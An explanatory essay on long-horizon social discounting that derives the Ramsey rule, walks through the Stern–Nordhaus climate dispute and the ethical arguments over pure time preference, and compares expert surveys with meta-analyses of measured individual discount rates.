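# Time preference and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution in long-horizon discounting: expert surveys against meta-analyses

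## How two numbers set the weight of the far future

Governments and economists use social discounting to compare benefits and costs that fall in different years. For example, a flood barrier costs money now and protects people for a century, and a tonne of carbon dioxide released this year does damage for even longer. An analyst converts each future amount into a present value, the sum today that counts as equal to it. The social discount rate is the yearly rate used in that conversion.

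Much of the argument about the right discount rate concerns two numbers. The pure rate of time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), is the percentage fall in the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption rises by one per cent. The expected growth of consumption also matters, but it is a forecast that can later be checked against actual growth, whereas no future observation will show which δ is right as a matter of public ethics.

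### Compounding

At 3% a year, £100 today grows to £103 next year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. For a benefit t years away the same step repeats t times, and one unit of benefit is worth

D = 1 / (1 + r)^t

today, where r is the discount rate. Economists call D the discount factor. Applied to a benefit of £1 million, it gives these present values:

| Years ahead | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 3% |
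|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £369,700 | £138,000 | £52,000 |
| 200 | £136,700 | £19,100 | £2,700 |
| 500 | £6,900 | £50 | 38p |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the present value of a benefit ten years away by less than a fifth. The same increase divides the present value by about 7 over a century, 50 over two centuries and 18,000 over five centuries. A disagreement over the rate that hardly affects the appraisal of a road scheme can therefore determine whether a benefit in the year 2500 counts at all.

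### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The standard derivation of r goes back to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who in 1928 worked out how much a nation should save. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the British Treasury, gives the full derivation. The steps below are the same, except that the review uses μ where most economists use η.

Start with social welfare as a sum, over all future years, of the utility that an average person gets from consumption:

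W = Σ exp(−δt) × U(cₜ)

Here cₜ is consumption per person in year t, and exp(−δt) is a discount factor on utility. If δ is zero, the factor equals one in every year, so a given amount of welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. If δ is 1%, welfare a century away counts 37% as much as the same welfare today.

The function U needs a shape. The usual choice is power utility, U(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), which turns into the natural logarithm of c when η = 1. What the derivation needs is its slope, the marginal utility of consumption:

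U′(c) = c^(−η)

Now take a small project that costs each person p today and pays each person b in year t. Welfare changes by

ΔW = −p × U′(c₀) + b × exp(−δt) × U′(cₜ)

The project breaks even when ΔW is zero. Rearranging gives the most that society should pay today per unit of future benefit:

p / b = exp(−δt) × (cₜ / c₀)^(−η)

If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then cₜ / c₀ equals exp(gt), and the two factors merge into exp(−(δ + ηg)t). That is a discount factor on consumption, with the yearly rate

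r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule. The British guidance that Freeman and Groom were reviewing uses δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which give a discount rate of 2.5%. The guidance adds a separate allowance for risk.

The term ηg is the wealth effect. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. Because η is multiplied by the growth rate g, it has no effect when growth is zero, and if consumption shrinks, a high η lowers the discount rate, possibly below zero. In a comment on British climate policy, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) distinguished the ethical roles of the two parameters. δ governs the trade-off between our own well-being and that of people who will exist only later, while η governs the trade-off between people's well-being regardless of when they live.

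The derivation makes some strong assumptions. It uses only the slope of U, so it applies to small projects and not to a policy that shifts the whole path of consumption. It also treats growth as known. When growth varies randomly from year to year, a cautious planner values future income a little more. To account for this, *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² from the discount rate, where σ² is the variance of growth. With σ at 2% and η at 1, this lowers the rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Persistent changes in growth, or rare disasters, can lower it much more.

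### Discounting welfare and discounting consumption

δ applies to welfare and r applies to consumption, and readers of the original papers can easily confuse them, because the name "social discount rate" has moved about. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, gives that name to δ. Drupp and colleagues, like most later writers, keep it for r.

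The choice of η makes a large difference even for someone who rejects pure time preference. Nordhaus calculated that the growth forecast of 1.3% a year in the British review he was criticising would raise consumption per person from about $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, roughly twelvefold. If δ is zero, an extra dollar in 2200 is then worth one twelfth of a dollar today with η = 1, about 1/150 with η = 2, and about 1/1,900 with η = 3. The calculation counts everyone's welfare equally, but an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of a person who consumes twelve times as much.

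The compounding table can be read the same way. With δ at zero and growth of 1% a year, η values of 1, 2 and 3 produce discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the three columns of the table. So two people who agree that all generations matter equally can value £1 million in five hundred years at £6,900 and 38p today, if one sets η at 1 and the other at 3.

### Why η is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution

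The same parameter also governs how a household in this model saves, which is why economists can look for η in data on interest rates and spending. Suppose the household can lend at an interest rate i. A pound that it does not spend this year becomes exp(i) pounds next year. It goes on moving money between the two years until the last pound is worth the same in both:

U′(c₀) = exp(i − δ) × U′(c₁)

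Put c^(−η) in place of U′ and take logarithms, and the condition becomes

growth of consumption = (i − δ) / η

Economists call this the Euler equation. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, the household plans for its consumption to grow 1/η percentage points faster. In this model, 1/η is therefore the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how strongly people shift consumption over time when the interest rate changes.

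| η | EIS | Change in consumption growth when i rises by 1 point | Value of an extra £1 after consumption doubles | r if δ = 0 and g = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 point | 50p | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 points | 25p | 2% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 points | 12.5p | 3% |

A low EIS means a high η, and in a growing economy a high η means a high discount rate. A household that barely reacts to interest rates dislikes uneven consumption and accepts it only for a large return. A society with the same dislike needs a high return before it will give something up for descendants who will already be much richer, because doing so widens the gap.

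The equality holds only in this model. With power utility summed over time, one parameter describes attitudes to both risk and timing. Richer models let the two differ.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The dispute that made these parameters famous began in the autumn of 2006, when the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, then the head of its economic service. Stern put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5% of world output a year at the least, "now and forever", and possibly 20%, and he called for immediate deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus replied within weeks. In his DICE model, which combines simple models of the climate and the world economy, the best policy had for years been to make modest cuts at first and much sharper ones later.

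| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, standard version | 3%, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | 2% | about 5% at first |
| Nordhaus, recalibrated version | 0.1% | 2.25 | 2% | about 4.6% |

Nearly all of Stern's 1.4% discount rate is the wealth effect, because his δ of 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity does not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus inferred his δ from the return on capital. If capital returns 5%, consumption grows at 2% and η is 1, then δ has to be 3%. The 5% and 2% come from a simplified example he used to explain his calibration; Drupp and colleagues put his long-term discount rate at 4.5%.

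Nordhaus ran his model three times to find out how much of the dispute was about discounting. With his standard parameters, the best carbon price was $17 per ton of carbon in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. He then changed only δ, to 0.1%, and the 2005 price rose to $159. In the third run he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed growth and returns on capital. The 2005 price fell to just under $20.

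Stern's own figure was $311, so discounting accounts for a factor of nine in a total difference of about eighteenfold. Nordhaus could not identify the source of the remaining factor of two because the two models differ, but he thought Stern had picked damage estimates from the high end of the literature.

Why does δ bite so hard here, and why does a higher η cancel it? Climate models usually treat damage as a share of output, so the loss in pounds grows along with the economy. If damages grow at g while the discount rate is δ + ηg, the net rate that applies to them is

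δ + (η − 1)g

When η = 1, growth does not affect the net discount rate on the damage, which equals δ. That rate starts at 3% in Nordhaus's standard run and is 0.1% with Stern's value of δ. If δ stays at 0.1% and growth is 2%, raising η to 2.25 adds 2.5 percentage points. The net rate is then 2.6%, close to the standard run's starting rate.

Nordhaus also considered a hypothetical climate effect that would lower world output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards, for ever. He calculated that, on Stern's parameters, preventing it would be worth 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion. The bare formula with a constant population gives nearer 8%, still a very high price for so small a loss. With δ at 3%, the same formula gives about 0.001%. In Stern's high-damage scenario, the average loss is under 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. Yet his headline number, the yearly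 equivalent "now and forever", is 14.4%, because the losses after 2200 outweigh those of the two centuries before.

Two further objections concern who pays. Nordhaus found that if governments applied Stern's parameters to all decisions, the world's net saving rate would almost double and consumption would drop by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. The future people who benefited from this saving would also be rich, with consumption of about $81,000 per person in 2200 even with the high damages.

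These objections are serious, but they apply to a particular pair of numbers. Nordhaus's last run uses the same near-zero δ as Stern's review and, by his own account, avoids the problem with saving. If one accepts that the model should match market returns, his evidence rules out combining a near-zero δ with an η of 1. Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, likewise traced Stern's formal result mainly to a very low discount rate and was sceptical of it, but he thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than the two camps made it appear.

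### What the numbers ought to be and what behaviour reveals

Economists disagree about whether δ and η are ethical judgements or facts about behaviour. On the prescriptive reading, a public decision-maker chooses how much later welfare should count and how much more a pound should count for the poor than for the rich, and the discount rate follows from those choices. On the descriptive reading, economists should infer δ and η from saving, interest rates and returns on capital, which show how people trade off present and future. This disagreement is why Drupp and colleagues treat Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 4.5% as the two ends of the debate. Official practice is split along the same line. The British Treasury and the German Environment Agency built their rates from δ + ηg, while the US Environmental Protection Agency, in its 2010 guidance, based its rate on market returns.

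Ramsey's original equation describes the best possible path of saving, on which the return on capital equals δ + ηg. Freeman and Groom quote Dasgupta's explanation that the return on capital is the rate at which society *can* exchange consumption between generations, while δ + ηg is the rate at which it is ethically permissible to do so. In actual economies, taxes, pollution and badly informed savers can make the two rates differ, and then someone has to decide which one should guide policy.

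Nordhaus defended the descriptive reading by comparing the economist to a marine biologist, who can study what fish eat without approving of it. The comparison works for forecasting but is less convincing for a carbon price, which is a recommendation. Freeman and Groom add that market prices probably leave out the well-being of people not yet born. A weakness of the prescriptive reading is that the answer depends on whose ethics the analyst consults. A government that ignores market returns may also pass over investments that would leave future people better off.

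Another limitation of market returns is that they determine only the sum δ + ηg. A return of 5% with growth of 2% fits both δ = 3% with η = 1 and δ = 0 with η = 2.5. The two pairs give the same discount rate while growth stays at 2%, but if growth slows to 1%, the first gives 4% and the second 2.5%. At those rates, £1 million two hundred years away is worth about £390 or about £7,200 today. Barrage and Nordhaus chose δ = 1% and η = 1.5 for the 2023 version of DICE, plus adjustments for risk.

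Discounting over centuries therefore requires separate evidence on δ and η. Economists have collected it in two ways, and the resulting values are far apart. Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts, whose median answers were 0.5% for δ and 1 for η. Other studies have measured behaviour, and meta-analyses have statistically combined the published estimates of each quantity. The pooled estimates of the EIS imply an η well above 1, and experiments on private impatience can yield rates of around 30% a year over short periods.

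## Should later welfare count for less? The arguments about pure time preference

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) point out in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that, at a δ of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years after an equally good one counts for half as much. The later life counts for less only because of its date, not because of the wealth effect, since the two people consume the same amount.

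Whether welfare should count for less because it comes later is an ethical question. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) found that philosophers tend to choose a lower δ than economists do, but there are serious arguments on both sides.

### The argument for zero

The case for δ = 0 rests on two premises:

1. Equal amounts of welfare have equal value, whoever enjoys them.
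2. The date at which someone lives is not in itself a morally relevant difference.

If both are true, a planner who adds up welfare over time should give every year the same weight.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed one exception, because our effects on posterity, and even posterity's existence, are less certain. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought it showed that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity".

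These statements assert a view more than they argue for it. Robert Solow was more careful in 1974, when he wrote that "in solemn conclave assembled" we ought to act as if the rate of time preference were zero. That leaves individuals free to be impatient in their own affairs. Ramsey may have made the same distinction between public and personal discounting. Before his 1928 paper, he had discounted the distant future in a talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) finds it convincing that the talk gave Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper gave the public one.

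The philosopher Simon Caney supports the second premise by arguing that a person's place in time does not make them more deserving or their needs more pressing. Opposition to pure time preference extends well beyond the British utilitarian tradition, to which Nordhaus had traced Stern's near-zero δ. Caney is not a utilitarian, and neither was John Rawls, who also rejected pure time preference. Parfit (1981) applied the view to energy policy, attacking the common belief that governments may care less about the more remote effects of their choices.

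Another line of argument is that a positive δ has absurd results. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or, slightly better off, in the next, and nobody else would be affected. By the Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, so Sarah should live later. Yet at a δ of 1%, a life that began a century later would have to be 2.7 times as good for the planner to prefer it.

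The example has limited relevance to policy. Chichilnisky and colleagues trace the conflict with the Pareto principle to choices that change when a given person lives. The conflict disappears if everyone's date of birth stays the same, and real policies do not move people from one century to another.

The philosopher John Broome asks what a positive δ implies about the past. If it applies to the past as well as the future, then at 1% a year a death two centuries ago was about seven times as bad as a similar death today, which hardly anyone believes. If it applies only to the future, judgements change as time passes. Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but values enjoyment on each future day 60% less than on the day before. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday both days count equally for him, so he regrets the choice,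 as he could have foreseen on Monday.

Greaves considers this a fairly mild inconsistency, since Ben regrets his plan but never tries to reverse it. It is milder still for a society. Mogensen argues in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that a society consists of different people at different times, with different loyalties, so it need not keep its preferences constant as a rational person would.

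A more practical difficulty is that generations overlap. A 2012 post on the blog Crooked Timber, *“Future generations” are already here*, points out that with δ at 3% and 25 years between generations, people over fifty count for twice as much as their children and four times as much as their grandchildren, even though all three may be alive at the same time. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, found more generally that, under standard assumptions, choosing a discount rate for future generations also determines how to weigh age groups living now, and that "caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly".

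People's own impatience gives some reason for a positive δ within one life, at least for those who think that satisfying preferences is what matters. But between generations, a planner has no single person's preference to satisfy, according to a 2019 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations*.

### May a generation favour itself?

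Kenneth Arrow found equal treatment of generations appealing but doubted that it binds a generation completely. He quoted Rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" In a lecture from the 1990s, Arrow assumed that each generation recognises a duty to treat all generations equally but does not feel compelled to sacrifice itself entirely to it. Saving then becomes a game between successive generations, and the outcome looks as if society were discounting the whole future at a steady rate.

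One reply uses a distinction that Cowen and Parfit had already drawn in 1992, between how valuable future welfare is and how much we must do about it. Arrow's doubt concerns the second question. A mother can buy her son a birthday present without believing that his pleasure is worth more than a stranger's. Likewise, a generation can keep something for itself while accepting that later welfare is equally valuable. Defenders of a positive δ can answer that their welfare function is meant to rank options by what a generation has most reason to choose, including for partial reasons, rather than by impartial value. The two sides would then disagree about whether a steady yearly discount is a sensible description of reasonable partiality.

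Mogensen has developed this defence in most detail. His title comes from Stern, who called the defence the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". Mogensen begins with a gap in Caney's reasoning. A man may care more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status, so caring less about later people need not imply that they have a lower status either. The next generation are our children, the one after our grandchildren, and the family tie weakens with each generation. Mogensen calls giving later generations less weight on this basis "discounting for kinship".

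One of Parfit's two objections to this idea was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people think it worse to turn a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger.

Parfit's other objection is stronger against a constant δ. He argues that we owe some concern to everyone and more to our kin, and that only the extra concern should shrink as kinship weakens. A remote descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen calculates that a δ of 1.5% makes one of us count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now, so we could accept that rate only if we also valued one of us above 1,710 living strangers. He considers this excessive clan loyalty.

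The same condition sets an upper limit on δ for any degree of partiality. If we may count one of our own as heavily as ten living strangers, which is already strong favouritism, the weight we give our descendants can fall no lower than a tenth of its starting value. Spread over 500 years, that fall is a δ of 0.46% a year, and over 1,000 years it is 0.23%. Kinship can therefore justify a noticeable δ for the next few generations, but the rate has to fall towards zero after that. Millner's model, in which planners may change their minds about ethics, also gives a low δ at long horizons, but for a different reason.

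Kinship also gives no reason to discount when a rich country chooses between cutting emissions and giving aid to poor countries now, because most of the people who benefit are strangers to its citizens on either option. Mogensen answers that climate policy is a decision for the whole world community, whose children are the entire next generation. He compares it to a case in which two mothers see their two children and a stranger drowning, and can save two of the three only by acting together. Each mother has a reason to save her own child, and together they have most reason to save both children. The analogy is attractive, but it requires humanity as a whole to have family reasons of its own, and Mogensen leaves open who exactly belongs to the group. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* offers a broader defence, which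 draws on equality and overlapping concern as well as special duties.

### The excessive-saving objection

Arrow also worried about how much the present generation would have to give up if all generations were treated equally. Investment earns a return, so a pound we save becomes more than a pound for someone later, and there may be a great many people later. A planner who weights everyone's welfare equally may therefore want the present generation to save most of its income.

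Ramsey himself admitted that his rule required saving "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Under the rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest attainable level, which he called Bliss. In his illustration, Bliss is 8 units of utility, and a family with £500 a year that spends £200 enjoys 3 units, which leaves a gap of 5. An extra pound of spending is worth about 1/60 of a unit to the family, so under the rule it should save £300 of its £500, because 300 × 1/60 = 5.

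A simpler model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that all income comes from capital, that capital always earns the return r, and that there is no technical progress. On the best path this return equals the discount rate, hence the same letter. The optimal saving rate s follows in three steps:

1. By the Euler equation, consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η a year.
2. A stock of capital K yields an income of rK. If society saves the fraction s of that income, capital grows at sr a year.
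3. Capital and consumption must grow at the same rate. If capital grew more slowly, it would eventually run out. If it grew faster, society would be accumulating wealth that nobody ever consumed.

Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

When δ is zero, r cancels out and the saving rate is simply 1/η. With a return of 5%, the formula gives these rates:

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 3% |
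|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 13% |

Saving at the top left rate would leave people nothing to live on. At η = 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich generation as to a poor one. Saving a little more lowers consumption once and raises it for every later generation. If the later generations never end, the total gain always outweighs the loss, however much people already save.

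In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Dasgupta applies the formula to three climate studies. William Cline's parameters, δ = 0 and η = 1.5, give a saving rate of 67%. Nordhaus's early parameters, δ = 3% and η = 1, give 40%, a rate China has reached. Stern's give 98%, which Dasgupta calls outlandish, especially as the formula gives the same answer for a society with hardly any capital.

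Arrow calculated that a zero δ could require people to save more than two thirds of their income. Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey similarly argued in 1981 that, if investment is productive and the horizon is long enough, the claims of the future would far outweigh present consumption. Freeman and Groom stress that this conclusion depends on what the economy can produce and how long it lasts, so it does not prove that every rational government must be impatient.

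People often complain that utilitarianism is too demanding because it asks the rich to give away most of what they have. Greaves observes that the complaint is stronger here, since the sacrifice would benefit people who will be richer than those who make it.

If the trouble is that poorer people pay for richer ones, the best reply is to raise η, which measures how much less an extra pound is worth to the rich. Raising η from 1 to 2 halves the saving rate (first column of the table) while still counting everyone's welfare equally. Dasgupta drew this conclusion instead of adopting a positive δ, as did Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz in their joint work.

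The choice between the two remedies matters most if growth stops. In that case, a planner who raised η and kept δ at zero stops discounting, while one who chose a positive δ still discounts the welfare of people who are no better off than we are.

The saving rate of 50% at η = 2 is still very high, but the model overstates it by leaving out technical progress, which would make later generations richer without any sacrifice on our part. Its "capital" also covers far more than factories and buildings. A return of 5% implies a stock worth twenty years of output, whereas produced capital alone is worth about three, and the difference includes education, health and ecosystems. National saving statistics omit much of the investment in these, so the 50% rate cannot fairly be compared with them.

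The consequences do not always count against a zero δ. In economies that depend on an exhaustible resource, Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found that a positive δ can make it optimal for consumption to decline towards zero in the long run, while Solow found that with δ = 0 it can rise indefinitely. Tjalling Koopmans, whose work underlies much of this debate, concluded that one should try out ethical assumptions in several plausible economies before settling on any. That seems right. The saving objection is strong against δ = 0 combined with η = 1, but much weaker against δ = 0 alone. Arrow found the objection convincing, but he also thought the case for limiting carbon dioxide held whatever the value of δ.

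A small positive δ also has odd implications. Freeman and Groom note that in an economy without growth or risk, a planner with δ = 0 is indifferent between a hospital today and the same hospital in 140 years. At a δ of 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years, which most people would also find strange. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher proposes keeping δ at zero in the welfare calculation and checking separately whether a policy places an unfair burden on the present. This works only if some institution reliably carries out the check.

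### Ranking infinite futures

Arrow regarded the saving objection as the weaker of his two arguments, and the one he called strong is about logic. If the future never ends, a world in which everyone enjoys one unit of welfare a year and a world in which everyone enjoys two both have an infinite total, so simple addition cannot rank them. If δ is 1%, the totals for a constant population of one are finite, at about 100 and 200, and the better world ranks higher.

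Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 showed that the problem goes beyond addition. Consider any method of giving a numerical score to infinite streams of welfare, and impose two conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** if one stream gives some generation more welfare and no generation less, it gets a higher score.
- **Continuity:** streams that differ only very slightly get nearly the same score.

Diamond, who credited the proof to Menahem Yaari, showed that no method can satisfy both conditions and still treat all generations equally.

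A simpler case shows the conflict. In world A, every second generation lives well and the others live badly. World B is the same, except that half of the badly-off generations live well too. B is better by monotonicity. But each world contains infinitely many good generations and infinitely many bad ones, so we could rearrange the generations of A into the pattern of B. If dates make no difference, the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts monotonicity. Diamond's result is stronger because it requires equal treatment only when finitely many generations change places, which is why it also needs continuity.

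One way out is to give up continuity. Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can then treat generations equally and keep the other conditions. Another way out is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some date onwards, the first stream's running total is never lower. This often gives sensible answers, but it cannot rank two streams whose running totals keep overtaking each other.

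The overtaking criterion fails on some problems, including one posed by the mathematician David Gale, in which a cake of fixed size has to feed infinitely many generations. Because extra cake is worth less to those who already have plenty, any unequal division can be improved by evening it out. But dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations gives each one nothing, which is the worst division possible. Chichilnisky and colleagues accept that neither the overtaking criterion nor its relatives deal with this case satisfactorily.

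The Koopmans–Diamond results, though, are of little help in choosing a discount rate in practice. Dasgupta pointed out that any positive δ satisfies the theorems, however small. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, at which a benefit 500 years away loses practically nothing. The theorems therefore give no reason to choose 1% over 0.1%. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that Koopmans and Diamond seem to have been thinking of a single consumer planning ahead, and that Arrow extended their results to generations.

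### Extinction risk is a different reason to discount

The future may also be finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that an equal-weight total makes sense if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has upper and lower limits. The planner then weights each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist. Sidgwick allowed this exception, and it was Stern's reason for setting δ at 0.1%.

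The arithmetic looks just like time preference. Let S(T) be the probability that humanity survives for T years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant h, then S(T) = exp(−hT), which has the same form as the discount factor exp(−δT). Rearranging gives the yearly hazard that a survival probability implies:

h = −ln S(T) / T

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that humanity has about an even chance of surviving the next century. That implies h = −ln(0.5)/100, or about 0.7% a year. The last column of the table extends the same formula to five centuries.

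| Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Chance of extinction within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.7% (Rees) | 50% | 97% |
| 1% (an older estimate cited in British guidance) | 63% | 99.3% |

An annual extinction risk of 1% implies that humanity will probably be gone within a century. The figure appealed in Britain partly because it happens to be close to the annual death rate, which is about 1% of the population. David Pearce and David Ulph noted the similarity in 1995.

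Ordinary deaths are no reason to discount social benefits, however, because other people take the places of those who die. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same population and the same welfare at every date. People die at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. A discount rate based on individual mortality would give the future less weight in the first society, even though future welfare is the same in both.

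h should be kept separate from δ because it is an estimate of a real risk. Evidence can change the estimate, and policy can change the risk itself. If a project is meant to prevent extinction, a fixed hazard in the discount rate leaves out the reduction in risk that the project is meant to achieve. A constant hazard can also mislead when the danger is temporary. If the risk is 1% a year for the next century and zero afterwards, humanity has a 37% chance of being alive in 500 years, whereas a constant 1% risk implies a 0.7% chance.

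Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who are likely to be poor, so an extra pound would be worth more to them. Allowing for that possibility lowers the discount rate, whereas adding a hazard to δ raises it.

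## Measured impatience and whether it bears on public decisions

Philosophers argue about how impatient a government should be, while economists and psychologists have spent four decades measuring how impatient people are about their own money and health. The measured rates are far higher than any proposed for public use. If governments should follow the public's preferences, these measurements seem to bear directly on δ.

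### What the experiments find

To measure impatience, a researcher offers people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and raises the later sum until they agree to wait. Howard (2013), in *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments*, gave students at Ohio State University a choice between $100 in one week and a sum from $100 to $132.50 in fourteen weeks. A student who refused $103.75 but accepted $105 wanted a return of 16% to 22% a year for waiting.

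*Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) pools 927 estimates of people's discount rates from 56 published studies. The mean is 80% a year and the median 37%, with estimates ranging from −40% to 1,370%.

Part of the high average comes from selective reporting. Imprecise experiments sometimes produce very high or negative rates by chance. Researchers tend to leave out negative rates, which look like mistakes because they imply that people would rather have less money later than more money now. Very high rates look less suspicious, so researchers keep them. Matousek and colleagues found that less precise estimates tended to be higher, which is the pattern this selection would produce.

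They corrected for the bias in several ways. Their preferred figure for the mean, 33% a year, comes from a method that keeps only the estimates precise enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and gives the most precise ones the most weight. Three related methods gave 28%, 25% and 15%. Comparing estimates only within the same study gave 34%, and using sample size as a stand-in for precision gave 63%.

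The correction is open to doubt. If researchers design their questions to detect low rates, they will measure low rates more precisely, and the same pattern will appear without selective reporting. Many experiments also never offer a later sum smaller than the earlier one, so they cannot produce a negative rate. Only 539 of the 927 estimates came with a standard error, so Matousek and colleagues had to approximate it for the rest.

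They also looked for features of the experiments that are associated with higher or lower rates. The table compares each case with a field experiment in which people from the general population choose between monetary gains.

| Feature of the experiment | Change in the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| The reward is better health | +35 points |
| The reward is something unusual, such as a holiday or a kiss from a film star | +44 points |
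| People choose between losses | −15 points |
| The experiment takes place in a laboratory | +16 points |
| The participants are students, in the field | +88 points |
| The participants are students, in a laboratory | +28 points |
| The payments are real, not hypothetical | about 0 |

People discount losses less than gains, perhaps because they dread losses and would rather get them over with. Experiments in Asia gave discount rates about 39 percentage points higher than those in Europe. Rates in Africa were more than 300 percentage points higher than in Europe, but that estimate rests on two studies.

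### A century at 33%

At 33% a year, £100 next year is worth £75 today, and £100 in ten years is worth less than £6. Over a century the discount factor is

1 / 1.33^100 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³

or about 4 parts in 10 trillion. The output of the whole world is roughly $100 trillion a year. A government that discounted at 33% would pay about $41 today to prevent the loss of all of it a hundred years from now. Even the lowest of the corrected rates, 15%, makes £1 million a century away worth about 85p.

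Matousek and colleagues suggest combining their results with estimates of η to work out δ for climate policy, and the economist Richard Tol has since used their data to calculate the cost of carbon emissions. Allowing for η changes little when the measured discount rate is this high. If people expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year and η is 2, the wealth effect accounts for 4 of the 33 percentage points, leaving 29 for δ.

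### Why 33% is not a value of δ

Someone who discounted everything at 33% a year would value £1,000 of pension income due in thirty years at 19p. Many people save for retirement at returns of a few per cent, which suggests that the experiments measure something besides patience.

The clearest candidate is the cost of borrowing. Suppose a woman can borrow and save at 5%, and a researcher offers her £100 now or £110 in a year. She should take the £110 however impatient she is, because she can borrow nearly £105 against it to spend today. If she instead owes money on a credit card at 25%, she should take the £100 however patient she is, because using it to pay off debt now saves her £125 next year. In both cases her answer depends on the interest rate she faces and not on her δ.

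The evidence fits this explanation. Health is harder than money to move from one year to another, and people discount it more. Students, who often cannot borrow much, also show higher discount rates. Ruggeri and colleagues put similar choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries and found more extreme or inconsistent long-term decisions where inflation was high, inequality was greater and financial conditions were worse. However, lower-income groups did not differ significantly, so a shortage of money does not fully explain the results. Matousek and colleagues conclude that current experiments may not isolate preferences from people's outside circumstances.

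People may also doubt that the later payment will arrive. A participant who sees a one in twenty chance that the researcher will fail to pay in three months needs about 5% more to justify waiting. That is 23% a year, even if the participant is not impatient at all. Many researchers, including Howard, therefore delay both payments, so that participants doubt each about equally. In the meta-analysis, this precaution made little difference to the estimated rates, so distrust is probably not their main cause.

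Small sums and short delays can also inflate the yearly rate. A person who will not wait three months for an extra $7 on $100 has a rate of roughly 30% a year, but may find $7 too little to bother about. Matousek and colleagues found lower rates where the stakes were larger relative to household spending.

Present bias, a special preference for immediate rewards, has a similar effect. In the usual model, a person multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a fraction β and also discounts it at a steady rate. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. Over a delay of one month, the 6% markdown for money is equivalent to a discount rate of more than 100% a year. Over ten years it is equivalent to about 0.6% a year, and over a century to less than 0.1%. Applying the one-month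 rate to a whole century would therefore repeat the markdown 1,200 times, although people make it only once.

It is uncertain how much of the 33% this explains. Freeman and Groom say the evidence on present bias concerns hours, days or months, but the average delay in Matousek and colleagues' data was about four years, and they found no clear link between the delay and the rate. Their average overstates the delay, because they could record only the longest of several delays for about two fifths of the estimates.

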